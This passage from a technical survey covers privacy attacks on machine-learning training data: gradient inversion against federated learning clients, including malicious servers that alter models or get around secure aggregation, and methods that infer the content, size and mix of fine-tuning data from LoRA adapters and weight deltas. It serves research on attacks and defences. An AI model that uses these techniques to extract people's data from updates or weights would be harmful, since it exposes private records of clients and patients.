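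Under this test, whether weights are personal data depends on the model. A small classifier trained with weight decay on 100 patients' photographs would be hard to call anonymous if its owner published the weights, although the experiments above reconstructed digits, animals, vehicles, plants and food rather than people. No attack of this kind has come close to reconstructing training examples from a model trained on millions of records. The owner of such a model still can't rely on the non-uniqueness theorems, because they assume an attacker who knows nothing about the data. Differential privacy would be stronger evidence of anonymity, because its limit on reconstruction also covers future attacks.

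## Recovering client data from federated learning updates

Finished weights combine the effects of every training step, whereas a federated learning server receives those effects almost one step at a time. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed federated learning for sensitive data on mobile devices. A central server sends the current model to many clients, such as phones or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends back only the change to the weights. The server averages these changes to update the model, then starts the next round.

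In the simplest version of federated learning, a client sends the server the gradient from a single batch. In federated averaging, the client takes several training steps and then sends its new weights. This cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in experiments by McMahan and colleagues. Either way, the server receives or can compute a weight delta, and it knows the starting weights because it supplied them. This delta reflects much less training than the difference between a published fine-tune and its base model, and may come from one photograph or a few sentences. Recovering the client's data from such an update is called gradient inversion.

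### One example in a linear layer

Take a linear layer that adds a constant, or bias, to each output, so that y = Wx + b. Write $\delta_i$ for the error at output i, the rate at which the loss changes with that output. As in the outer-product form of a training step, the gradient for each weight is an error times an input. The bias behaves like a weight whose input is always 1, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i x_j, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \delta_i, \qquad x_j = \frac{\partial L/\partial W_{ij}}{\partial L/\partial b_i}$$

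whenever $\delta_i$ isn't zero. With the input (3, −1) and an error of 0.2, the client sends a weight gradient of (0.6, −0.2) and a bias gradient of 0.2. Dividing the first by the second gives back (3, −1). The same division recovered a linear classifier's one unknown record, but here the server doesn't need to know any other records. If the client sends its weights after one step instead, the learning rate multiplies both gradients and cancels.

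With a second example, (1, 1), whose error is 0.1, the gradients add up to (0.7, −0.1) for the weights and 0.3 for the bias, and the division gives (2.33, −0.33). This is an average of the two examples, weighted two thirds to the first and one third to the second, in proportion to their errors. A layer with many outputs gives the server many such averages in different proportions. If a neuron responds to only one of the examples, the other example's error at that neuron is zero, and the division gives the exact example that the neuron responds to.

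*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) proves that the server can recover a single input to any network of fully connected layers with a bias, provided that each layer has a non-zero error somewhere. Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers and end with a fully connected one, so the division recovers only the input to the last layer, which is the network's summary of the image. *iDLG* (Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen, 2020) shows that the server can also extract the label from the last layer with certainty. Under the usual loss for classifiers, a class's error is the probability that the model gave it, minus 1 if the class is correct, so only the correct class has a negative error.

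### Searching for an image

To recover the image itself, Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, used a search. The server starts with a random image x and label y, computes the gradient they would have produced, and adjusts both to bring it closer to the gradient g that the client sent:

$$\min_{x,\,y}\ \lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y) - g \rVert^2$$

This worked very well on a small network with random weights. When Geiping and colleagues tried it on a trained ResNet, it failed completely. They changed the objective to

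$$\min_{x}\ 1 - \frac{\langle \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y),\, g\rangle}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(\theta; x, y)\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert} + \alpha\,\mathrm{TV}(x)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so it depends only on their directions. Geiping and colleagues argue that a gradient's length mainly reflects how well the model already fits the example, while its direction carries information about the example's content. The total variation, TV(x), is a simple image prior (an assumption about what images look like) that penalises noise by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels.

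The new objective raised the similarity score on the trained ResNet from 7 to 14 decibels, although it did worse than the old one on the small untrained network. Most of the gain probably came from the cosine, because replacing it with the squared distance in a separate test lowered the score from 20.1 to 15.1, while dropping the prior lowered it only to 20.0. *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) used a much stronger prior, a generative model trained on similar images, because the gradient alone is often not enough to reconstruct an image. It also showed that the server can learn such a prior from the gradients it receives over many rounds.

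The results vary a lot from image to image. From the gradients of a 152-layer ResNet, Geiping and colleagues recovered clearly recognisable photographs of two fish, but almost nothing of a black swan. Larger batches make the search harder because the server has to find all the images at once from their average gradient. With 100 small photographs in a batch, only a few of the reconstructions were recognisable.

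Training for several local steps hindered reconstruction less. A server that knows the learning rate and the number of steps can repeat the steps on its candidate image and compare the total change with the client's update. For a single image, 100 local steps did not reduce the quality of the reconstruction, although this test used an untrained network.

### Exact recovery of text

Text is harder to recover through small adjustments because words are discrete. But a language model's vocabulary is finite, so the server can test every token in it. *DAGER* (2024) introduced an attack that does this.

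In a transformer's first attention layer, the gradient for a weight matrix is a sum of outer products, one per token in the batch. Each pairs an error with the token's embedding. If the batch has b tokens and the embeddings have d numbers, with b less than d, the gradient has rank b at most. Under mild conditions, the embeddings of the client's tokens all lie in the b-dimensional space that the gradient spans, and other embeddings almost certainly don't. With d = 3, for example, two tokens define a plane, and an unrelated third vector is very unlikely to lie in it. The attack has three steps:

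1. Use the SVD to find the space that the first layer's gradient spans.
2. For every token in the vocabulary and every position in the text, measure how far the embedding is from that space, and keep the tokens at a distance of nearly zero.
3. Assemble the sentences one token at a time. In models like GPT-2, the second layer's input at each position depends only on the text so far. The server can therefore test each possible next token against the second layer's gradient.

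GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. For a batch of 32 texts with 391 tokens in total, the first check left fewer than 300 possible opening tokens, and the second left only the 32 correct ones. The table shows the percentage overlap in single words between the recovered and original film reviews.

| Texts per batch | GPT-2 (d = 768) | Llama-2 7B (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | 100 |
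| 32 | 98 | 100 |
| 64 | 3 | 98 |
| 128 | 0 | 99.7 |

The attack fails once the number of tokens approaches the embedding length d, so larger models, which have longer embeddings, can leak more. It also worked after local training, with an overlap of 95% after ten passes over 16 reviews in batches of four. BERT is better protected because its second-layer inputs depend on the whole sentence, so the server has to try complete combinations. The overlap for BERT was 100% for single texts but only 37% to 74% for batches of eight, depending on the dataset.

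With LoRA, the limit is the adapter's rank if that is smaller than d. At rank 256, *DAGER* still reports an overlap of 94–95%. Many adapters have a much lower rank, which seems to offer some protection.

### Servers that alter the model

The servers in these attacks follow the protocol and only analyse what they receive. A malicious server can also choose what to send to the clients, and Geiping and colleagues consider reconstruction nearly trivial in that case. In principle, the server could set the weights so that inputs pass through the network unchanged and each input dominates a different part of the gradient. In the two-example average above, this would mean making one of the errors negligible.

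*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, AISTATS 2026) applied the idea to LoRA. The server alters both the frozen pretrained model and the adapter before sending them to clients. Each column of the gradient for the matrix B then consists almost entirely of one token's embedding. A rank-4 adapter reveals four tokens, and adapters in four layers reveal 16, so a low rank doesn't protect the client.

The experiments simulated 100 clients that fine-tuned a text classifier with rank-4 adapters on texts of 16 tokens. When each update came from one text, the recovered texts scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences, for three of the four models. For the fourth, BERT-large, they scored between 0.73 and 0.82. With eight texts per update, the attack recovered at least 98% of the tokens, and with 64 texts it recovered between 42% and 52%. It also recovered small photographs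 from an image model.

Sami and colleagues report that *DAGER* did much worse when the rank was below the length of the text. The comparison favours their own attack, which alters the model, while *DAGER* does not. The alterations also ruin the model by making it put every text in the same class, so a client who tested it before training would notice. Sami and colleagues reply that training usually runs in the background, for example overnight, and that the attack needs only one round. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, cite evidence that clients can detect such tampering if they check for it.

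### Defences and their costs

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In the basic version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If their updates are 5 and 8 and the random number is 40, the server receives 45 and −32, which look random but still sum to 13. For a server that only observes, the sum is like an update computed on one very large batch containing all the clients' data. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that attacks at the time worked only on batches of up to 100, and predicts that secure aggregation would stop eavesdropping completely.

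A malicious server can bypass secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the clients' updates, by sending different models to different clients. Sami and colleagues sent the altered adapter to one client and an adapter that produces a zero gradient to the others, so the sum contained only the target's update. The attack recovered every token of the 16-token texts with both 25 and 100 clients. Clients could prevent this by checking that they all received the same model.

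Changing the gradients before sending them doesn't reliably protect client data. Zhu and colleagues recommended pruning, which sets the smallest entries to zero. But *Learning To Invert* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defeated gradient compression by training a model on auxiliary data to turn gradients back into inputs. Even pruning 99% of the entries had no effect on MineGrad, because the entries that carry the text are almost the only ones that aren't zero. Dropout in the attention layers reduced the share of tokens recovered to 92–95% at a dropout rate of 10%, and to about 60% at 40%.

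Random noise with a standard deviation of up to 1 did little to stop MineGrad, but clipping the gradients to 1 stopped it. If clipping only shortens a gradient, though, the gradient's direction still identifies the token. Sami and colleagues already use direction when clients use the Adam optimiser, so an adapted attack might work despite clipping.

Differential privacy limits reconstruction from updates as well as from finished weights. But to protect against the server, clients have to add the noise before the server sees their updates, and ε grows with every round. Geiping and colleagues call differential privacy the only way to guarantee security, but warn that it significantly reduces accuracy. They describe differential privacy and secure aggregation as costly to implement, though they give no figures, and this gives companies a reason to do without them. Outside federated learning,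 Ran and colleagues found that differential privacy greatly slowed their fine-tuning of Llama-2, and judged it impractical.

### Attacks under realistic conditions

Many demonstrations used conditions that are unusual in practice, such as clients not updating their batch normalisation statistics during training. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. In *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) found earlier attacks impractical when clients do update these statistics, and developed an attack that works in that case.

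Valadi and colleagues tested five modern image classifiers in their standard form against a server that only observes. They gave the attacker one image per update, the correct label and a network without dropout. Only Swin-T leaked recognisable structure, and adding a second image to the batch reduced its reconstruction to noise. The attack failed completely on three object detectors when clients trained them normally. One of them, YOLOv8-nano, leaked a faint image when its normalisation used fixed statistics.

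A failed search doesn't prove that the information is missing, so Valadi and colleagues also examined the search objective. At points between random noise and the true image, they checked whether a step towards the image improved the match more than the best of ten random steps. For YOLOv8-nano in normal training, a random step did better 97% of the time, so the objective gave the search almost no guidance. With fixed statistics, a random step never did better. They also tested models adapted to small images, starting the search from a noisy copy of the true image. For three of the five models, the results were only about as good as the starting point, which suggests that the gradient added little.

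These findings are limited because each setting used a single target image and the attacks had no learned image priors, which can make attacks considerably stronger. Valadi and colleagues also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble those they found vulnerable. Their results don't cover text, which *DAGER* recovers almost perfectly without altering the model.

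Judgements about this risk already affect real projects. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart failure patients would return to hospital. In 2023, Sweden's data protection authority concluded that the local weights might contain sensitive information that another participant could reconstruct, and the project was not extended. The project used tables of patient data, and Valadi and colleagues did not test tabular data, so their results can't show whether the regulator was too cautious.

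## Predicting the task, content and size of fine-tuning data from LoRA adapters

Anyone can download a published LoRA adapter, whereas only the server sees the updates in federated learning. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes vast public collections of adapters, such as those on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Han and colleagues point out in the W2T paper that many adapters come with little or no information about their training.

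Adapters also suit the shadow-model method because they are small, take little compute to train, and share the same neuron order when made for the same base model. Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, trained 100,000 adapters for the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2,096 GPU hours, or about 75 seconds each.

### One update, many pairs of factors

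An adapter file stores the factors B and A, not their product, and different factors can have the same product. At rank 1, for example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&6\\4&12\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&6\end{pmatrix}$$

A LoRA adapter stores a weight update as the product of two matrices, B and A. Halving B and doubling A changes the stored numbers but not the fine-tuned model. More generally, at rank r, any invertible r by r matrix G gives an equivalent adapter, because $(BG)(G^{-1}A) = BA$. A rank-8 adapter has infinitely many equivalent versions, since G has 64 entries that can vary continuously, whereas a network's neurons can be reordered in a huge but finite number of ways.

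Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on LoRAs*, compared five ways of presenting an adapter to a meta-classifier:

- **Raw factors.** The meta-classifier reads the entries of B and A as one long list.
- **Aligned factors.** The program first rotates each adapter's factors to match those of a reference adapter as closely as possible. This deals with rotations, which are only some of the possible matrices G.
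- **Singular values.** These don't depend on G, but they leave out the directions. Changing the sign of B reverses the whole update without changing any singular value.
- **The product BA.** This doesn't depend on G either, and it keeps all the information. But it has far more entries than the factors.
- **GL-net.** This network multiplies the factors by learned matrices Φ and Ψ, which shrink their long sides to about 32, and then multiplies the results together.

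In GL-net, G cancels:

$$(\Phi B G)(G^{-1} A \Psi^\top) = \Phi\,(BA)\,\Psi^\top$$

For each adapted weight matrix, the result is a table of about 32 by 32 numbers, which an ordinary network then takes as input. GL-net never has to compute the large product BA.

Putterman and colleagues trained three collections of adapters. For the first, they trained each adapter for Stable Diffusion on 21 photographs of one celebrity, and the meta-classifier predicted five traits of that person, such as facial hair. For the second, they used images from some of ten classes, and the meta-classifier predicted which classes, or how many. For the third, they trained adapters for Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, on science questions from some of 19 sources. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on adapters held out for testing.

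| Input | Celebrity traits | Which image classes | How many classes | Question sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 72.4 | 49.6 | 20.9 | 51.6 |
| Aligned factors | 87.2 | 87.8 | 35.2 | 55.0 |
| Singular values | 77.3 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 55.1 |
| Product BA | 89.1 | 88.9 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| GL-net | 91.3 | 90.4 | 46.8 | 60.5 |

The raw factors were almost useless. With them, the meta-classifier scored 72.4% on celebrity traits in every run, so it had probably just learned to give the most common answers. The question sources were hard to identify from any input, perhaps because all 19 supplied the same kind of science question. GL-net could still predict the language adapters' accuracy on a science test from their weights, with an R² of 0.987 (1 would be perfect).

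### W2T's canonical form

W2T, the method of Han and colleagues, removes the ambiguity from the data before any network reads it. It converts every equivalent pair of factors to the same canonical form, the singular value decomposition of BA:

1. Use QR decomposition to write $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$. The columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each R is only r by r.
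2. The update is now $Q_B (R_B R_A^\top) Q_A^\top$. Compute the SVD of the small matrix in the middle.
3. Multiply the resulting directions by $Q_B$ and $Q_A$ to get the output directions u and input directions v of the full update. The singular values σ stay the same.

In the rank-1 example, the first pair of factors has lengths √20 and √10, and the second has lengths √5 and √40. Both pairs give σ = √200 ≈ 14.1, with u ≈ (0.45, 0.89) and v ≈ (0.32, 0.95). Changing the signs of both u and v would leave the product unchanged, so W2T also applies a fixed rule for signs. In Han and colleagues' tests, this method took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for an SVD of the full matrix.

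W2T then turns each component into a token, a short vector that encodes u and v and is scaled and shifted according to σ. A transformer processes the tokens of each weight matrix together and combines them into one vector, giving components with a large σ more influence. A second transformer combines the vectors from all the adapted matrices into a single vector for the adapter, taking into account each matrix's layer and type. A classifier predicts the labels from that vector.

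Han and colleagues tested W2T on three collections of rank-8 adapters. The first had 10,177 Stable Diffusion adapters, each trained on photographs of one celebrity and labelled for 40 traits. The second had 11,788, each trained on a single photograph of a bird and labelled for 312 traits. The third had 20,000 adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B, each trained on one short text and labelled with which of 28 emotions the text expresses. The table gives the AUC, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

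| Meta-classifier | Celebrities | Birds | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, raw factors | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Convolutional network, raw factors | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Vision transformer, raw factors | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GL-net | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| W2T | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

When Han and colleagues gave W2T the raw factors instead of the canonical form, its scores on the celebrity adapters fell close to those of the other raw-factor networks. GL-net did as well as W2T on celebrities, so whether a network handles the symmetry seems to matter more than how it does so. W2T identified the celebrity's gender 98% of the time.

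The emotion results are weak even for W2T. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 6% across the 28 emotions. Each emotion adapter was trained on a single text between one and four times, whereas the celebrity adapters were trained for 100 to 200 steps. The emotion adapters' weights had therefore probably barely changed.

Han and colleagues also tested whether W2T could find adapters trained for the same task. They took a version trained only to predict adapters' accuracy on science questions and used it to compare adapters for four other tasks: harder science questions, yes-or-no questions, school mathematics and programming. For adapters trained on 256 examples, the most similar of 1,296 candidates was trained for the same task 71% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice. For adapters trained on a single example, this fell to 38%. W2T did worst on mathematics,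 where comparing the raw weights ranked the candidates better.

### Counting the training images

In Putterman and colleagues' tests, singular values were a poor input for predicting which image classes an adapter had been trained on, but by far the best for predicting how many. Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, had already found that singular values reveal the number of training images. An attacker trying to reconstruct a training set could use this number to tell when the set is complete. A stock photography company could use it to check how many of its pictures a customer had used.

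Salama and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on one to six images with all other settings fixed. The update's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) was larger when there were fewer images. The singular values were also larger, and the largest of them separated the dataset sizes best. They suggest this happens because a model overfits faster to a small dataset. With the number of steps fixed, training repeats a single image six times as often as each image in a set of six.

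Their method, DSiRe, works as follows:

1. Choose a few possible dataset sizes, and fine-tune adapters of each size on 15 different subjects.
2. For each layer of the target adapter, find the training adapter whose singular values in that layer are the most similar.
3. Let each layer vote for the dataset size of its match, and return the size with the most votes.

The table compares DSiRe with a version that uses only the norm of each layer, on adapters for 35 new subjects.

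| Possible numbers of images | Norm only, correct | DSiRe, correct | DSiRe, average error in images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 65.3% | 69.3% | 0.36 |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 85.3% | 86.1% | 1.48 |
| 1, 50, 100, 500, 1,000 | 86.5% | 91.9% | 41.8 |

The wide gaps between the possible sizes make the task easier. DSiRe can only return a size from its list, so its best possible answer for an adapter trained on 37 images is 40. Accuracy depends heavily on the voting, and dropped to 49% in the middle row when Salama and colleagues instead compared the singular values of all layers at once. DSiRe needs few shadow models, and adapters trained on a single subject were enough for about 80% accuracy.

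The size of an update also depends on the learning rate and the number of steps, so an adapter trained on few images at a low learning rate could resemble one trained on many at a higher rate. Adding mirror images to the training data, a common way to enlarge a small dataset, cut DSiRe's accuracy from 86% to 60%. Salama and colleagues present this as a defence, but an adapter's maker who adds mirror images only to improve training can also mislead the method. A later workshop version, *Dataset Size Recovery from Fine-Tuned Model Weights*, reports that DSiRe also works for other kinds of data, architectures and fine-tuning.

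### The 100,000-adapter study

Duszenko and Bielak's collection covers 264 concepts, such as particular dog breeds, in ten broad categories. They trained each adapter at rank 1 for 200 steps on 4 to 15 images. Their classifiers used up to 50,000 of the adapters and predicted the category, not the concept. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy for five ways of representing an adapter, where guessing would give 10%.

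| Representation | 1,000 adapters | 10,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99,648 weights | 15.6% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| 200 principal components (1,000 in the last column) | 42.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| 5 to 7 statistics of the whole list of weights | 16.2% | 64.8% | 93.2% |
| The same statistics for each factor in each layer | 33.2% | 44.2% | 63.7% |
| The same statistics for each layer's product BA | 37.5% | 52.6% | 44.5% |

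Principal component analysis, which compresses the weights to the combinations that vary most between adapters, worked best on the smaller collections. Raw weights needed tens of thousands of examples. Raw weights may have done better here than in the other studies because G is a single number at rank 1, so the factors are ambiguous only in scale and sign.

The third row is hard to believe. It implies that five numbers, such as the mean and maximum of all the weights, identify the category as well as the complete list of weights does. Yet the statistics for each factor, which contain most of the same information and much more, did far worse. The first and third rows are also nearly identical at every size, which may be due to a mistake in the experiment.

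The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of representation. With only 1,000 adapters, a classifier that read a single cross-attention layer reached 97%. In Stable Diffusion, cross-attention brings the text prompt into the image. The best results came from its value matrices, which take encodings of the prompt as input. Most self-attention layers, which do not take the prompt as input, gave results close to guessing.

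However, every training prompt had the form "a photo of sks dog", with the category's name at the end. Since training leaves traces of a layer's inputs in its weights, the classifier may have detected the word "dog" rather than anything about the photographs. If so, an investigator could learn little from the result about an adapter trained with vague or misleading captions.

Duszenko and Bielak also tested whether harmful training data can be detected from adapters. They trained 160 adapters, half on sexually explicit anime and manga images and half on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A classifier using the best layer was 98% accurate. But they chose that layer based on its evaluation results, the test set had only 32 adapters, and the classifier could have succeeded by telling drawings from photographs. A fairer test would include adapters trained on harmless manga.

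### New datasets, recipes, ranks and base models

In most of these studies, the training and test adapters came from the same collection. Duszenko and Bielak's test adapters covered the same concepts as their training adapters, so a classifier could label an adapter "dog" because it had been trained on other adapters for the same breed. Han and colleagues' celebrity results are stronger in this respect, since each person had only one adapter and so nobody in the test set also appeared in the training set.

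*Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) reports a stricter test on language models. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B on 18 public datasets in five domains: medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. For each dataset in turn, he trained a classifier on adapters from the other 17 and used it to predict the domain of the held-out dataset. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

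| What the classifier used | Correct domain, new dataset | Correct dataset, already seen |
|---|---|---|
| 48 statistics of the weights | 42% | 100% |
| Internal activations on 200 neutral prompts | 61% | 100% |
| Answers to the same prompts | 64% | 94% |

The weight statistics identified a familiar dataset every time, even when Rane added adapters trained on fresh samples from the same datasets. They were much less reliable at predicting the domain of a new dataset. The 95% interval for the 42% accuracy, adjusted for the dependence between adapters from the same dataset, runs from 19% to 64%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The best predictions came from running the model on prompts such as "Describe your morning routine", which anyone with the adapter and its base model can do.

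These results probably understate what the weights contain. Rane's statistics cover the size of the updates, their singular values and how they are spread across layers, but leave out the directions u and v, which GL-net and W2T use. The classifier also had only two or three other datasets from the domain it had to recognise. *Extracting information from fine-tuned weights*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, also reports that the weights of fine-tuned language models capture information about their training sets, and that a model's final weights can in some cases be predicted from a partly finished fine-tune. This could reduce the compute needed for shadow models, because investigators could stop each training run early.

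Changes in rank mainly hurt methods based on singular values. When Rane applied a classifier trained on weight statistics from rank-16 adapters to ten adapters of rank 8 or 64, it identified the right domain for only three and labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical. Putterman and colleagues trained GL-net on rank-4 celebrity adapters, and it worked well at ranks up to 32, though somewhat less well at rank 1. Models given the product BA had similar results, but those given singular values did not transfer well.

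There is less evidence on whether these classifiers work across different training recipes. Putterman and colleagues randomly varied the learning rate and number of steps in two of their three collections, and Han and colleagues also varied both for the celebrity adapters, so their classifiers work despite some variation. But all the adapters in these studies came from the researchers' own training scripts. Adapters on public sites may differ in their captions, the layers adapted and many other ways. Some are also mixtures of several adapters, which W2T doesn't handle.

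Moving to another base model is harder still, because the same direction in the weights can have a different effect there. W2T lost almost no performance when Han and colleagues trained it on adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on adapters for version 1.5, but these models are closely related. DSiRe was 77% accurate on adapters for Stable Diffusion 2, a separately trained model, but Salama and colleagues used new shadow adapters for that test. Putterman and colleagues leave a meta-classifier that works across base models to future work. For now, an investigator who finds an adapter for an unfamiliar base model has to train new shadow adapters first.

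## Recovering the texts and data mixture behind a fine-tuned language model

The classifiers that read LoRA adapters return only a label or a number. Someone who wants to retrain a similar model or check a developer's account of the data needs the texts, a substitute that works about as well, or at least the share of each kind of text. The gradient searches that reconstruct training images don't carry over directly to text, because tokens are discrete.

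### Choosing documents that match the weight delta

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, therefore select existing documents from a public corpus. Ideally they would find the dataset that turns the base weights $\theta_0$ into the released weights $\theta_f$, but testing each candidate dataset would take a training run. They assume instead that suitable documents push the base model towards the final one. A training step on document x moves the weights along $-\nabla\ell(x;\theta_0)$, where ℓ is the loss, so they look for a set B of documents with a large value of

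$$\sum_{x \in B} -\nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f-\theta_0)$$

SELECT adds documents one at a time so that their combined weight update points along the weight delta. Picking the documents with the highest individual scores would maximise the total score, but it tends to pick near-duplicates. Suppose the delta points along (1, 1), and three documents would move the weights by (3, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 2). The first two have the highest scores (4 each, against 3 for the third), but their updates add up to (6, 2), which points too far towards the first axis. The first and third add up to (4, 3), which is much closer to the delta's direction.

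Four approximations make this workable:

1. The fine-tuned model labels the documents, since web text comes without the labels that a classification loss needs.
2. The program computes gradients only for the last layer.
3. A random projection shrinks each gradient to 4,096 numbers while roughly preserving dot products.
4. Gradients change during training, and the real intermediate checkpoints are missing. The program therefore averages the scores over synthetic checkpoints on the straight line between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$.

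Morris and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 examples of each of three classification tasks. They then selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a fresh copy of the base model on them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training data | AG News (4 topics) | DBPedia (14 topics) | IMDB (positive or negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 65.6 | 40.2 | 55.2 |
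| Highest individual scores | 48.0 | 20.5 | 53.2 |
| SELECT | 80.1 | 59.9 | 63.8 |
| Original data | 88.3 | 88.0 | 80.9 |

Only part of this result comes from the weight delta. On AG News, random passages already gave 65.6% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing, because the fine-tuned model had labelled them. The delta accounts for the other 14 points. Morris and colleagues also used a validation set, which an outsider might not have, to choose the best of 100 training passes.

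They next fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B on web pages from the MSMARCO collection and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Random documents gave 3.3, SELECT 2.3 and the original data 2.0. On the 1B model, however, SELECT's 2.61 was hardly better than the 2.63 from simply choosing the documents with the lowest perplexity. (The paper is inconsistent about this experiment, and in one place describes MSMARCO as the pool of candidates.)

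Accuracy depends heavily on the pool from which texts are chosen. For AG News, it was 74% with a pool of general web pages and 36% with film reviews. The optimiser mattered less. SELECT beat random selection whichever of three optimisers was used in the original training and whichever was used in the repeat.

### Equivalent data and original data

On AG News, SELECT closed almost two thirds of the accuracy gap between random passages and the original data, but the texts it selected were hardly more like the originals than random passages were. Morris and colleagues measured each dataset's distance from the original data using embeddings that represent each text's meaning. The distance was 1.11 for random passages, 1.07 for SELECT's texts, and 0.685 when they replaced every selected text with an original. In the Llama experiments, it was about 1.33 for every method.

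SELECT thus finds data that has a similar effect on the model, not necessarily the original data that the developer used. In the main tests, it couldn't have found the originals because the pool contained none of them. When Morris and colleagues added the originals, accuracy and similarity rose with the originals' share of the pool. But a random selection would also include more originals as their share rose, and Morris and colleagues don't report how many of the texts SELECT chose were originals.

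Sampling text from the fine-tuned model can get closer to the originals. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) generated a million texts with OLMo 2 13B, a model with public training data, and looked up the nearest training example for each. One generated arithmetic question differed from a training question only in some wording and the wrong answer options. A character-by-character comparison scored this pair at 0.70, below the usual threshold of 0.9 for memorised text, while an embedding comparison scored it at 0.99. They estimate that string matching undercounts such leaks at least tenfold.

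They also fine-tuned a 7B base model on about 930,000 generated examples. On most of eight benchmarks, it did about as well as a model trained on the original examples, but it scored 50% on following instructions, compared with 66% for the other model. Another language model, Gemini 2.5, had filtered and processed the generated examples, which may partly explain how well the 7B model did.

An odd detail can identify the original training data better than a close paraphrase can. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) describes a method that amplifies the differences between the token probabilities of a fine-tuned model and its base, without reading the weights. The method recovered facts the researchers had planted and a fictional persona accidentally introduced by the language model that wrote the training data. An investigator is unlikely to come up with such a persona by guessing what the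 data was about.

### WARP: estimating shares from the weights

Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, also compare gradients with the weight delta, but to estimate the share of each domain (kind of text) in the fine-tuning data. The investigator needs a complete list of the domains and some labelled examples from the same source as the training data. The method has four steps:

1. Create 15 reference checkpoints between the base and fine-tuned weights, $\tilde\theta_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\theta_0 + \alpha_t\,\theta_f$, with $\alpha_t$ rising from near 0 to near 1.
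2. At each checkpoint, compute an alignment score for each labelled example $x_i$:

$$m_{i,t} = \frac{-\nabla\ell(x_i;\tilde\theta_t)\cdot(\theta_f-\tilde\theta_t)}{\lVert\theta_f-\tilde\theta_t\rVert}$$

3. Rescale the scores at each checkpoint to run from 0 to 1, and average them within each domain.
4. Convert the resulting table, with one row per domain and one column per checkpoint, into shares that add up to 1.

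On a straight line, the direction $\theta_f-\tilde\theta_t$ is the same at every checkpoint, so only the gradients change. The untrained readout for step 4 averages each row to get $s_k$ and gives domain k a share proportional to $e^{s_k/\tau}$, where τ controls how uneven the shares are. The trained readout is a small neural network that learns the conversion by training on shadow models with known mixtures.

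Huang and colleagues tested WARP on four text-classification datasets, treating each class as a domain. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 40 models on different mixtures of 5,000 examples. They trained the readout on 32 of the models and tested it on the other eight, rotating which eight were held out. The table gives the mean absolute error per domain, averaged over the datasets. Each WARP entry uses the interpolation method that performed best. An error of 0.046 means the estimated shares were off by 4.6 percentage points on average.

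| Method | BERT | GPT-2-Small |
|---|---|---|
| Random mixture | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| Equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Membership inference, added up by domain | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP, untrained readout | 0.086 | 0.127 |
| WARP, trained readout | 0.046 | 0.104 |
| Trained readout, real checkpoints | 0.074 | 0.121 |

Real checkpoints from the training run gave worse results than interpolated ones, which Huang and colleagues attribute to noise in real training. They state that the untrained readout beats all the baselines, but it did worse than membership inference on BERT. On GPT-2-Small with AG News, the untrained readout's error was 0.183 at convergence and 0.193 after overtraining, slightly worse than the 0.179 from assuming equal shares. The trained readout's error stayed between 0.124 and 0.147. On the dataset with ten classes, the trained readout had an error of 0.063 on GPT-2-Small, barely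 better than the 0.069 from assuming equal shares.

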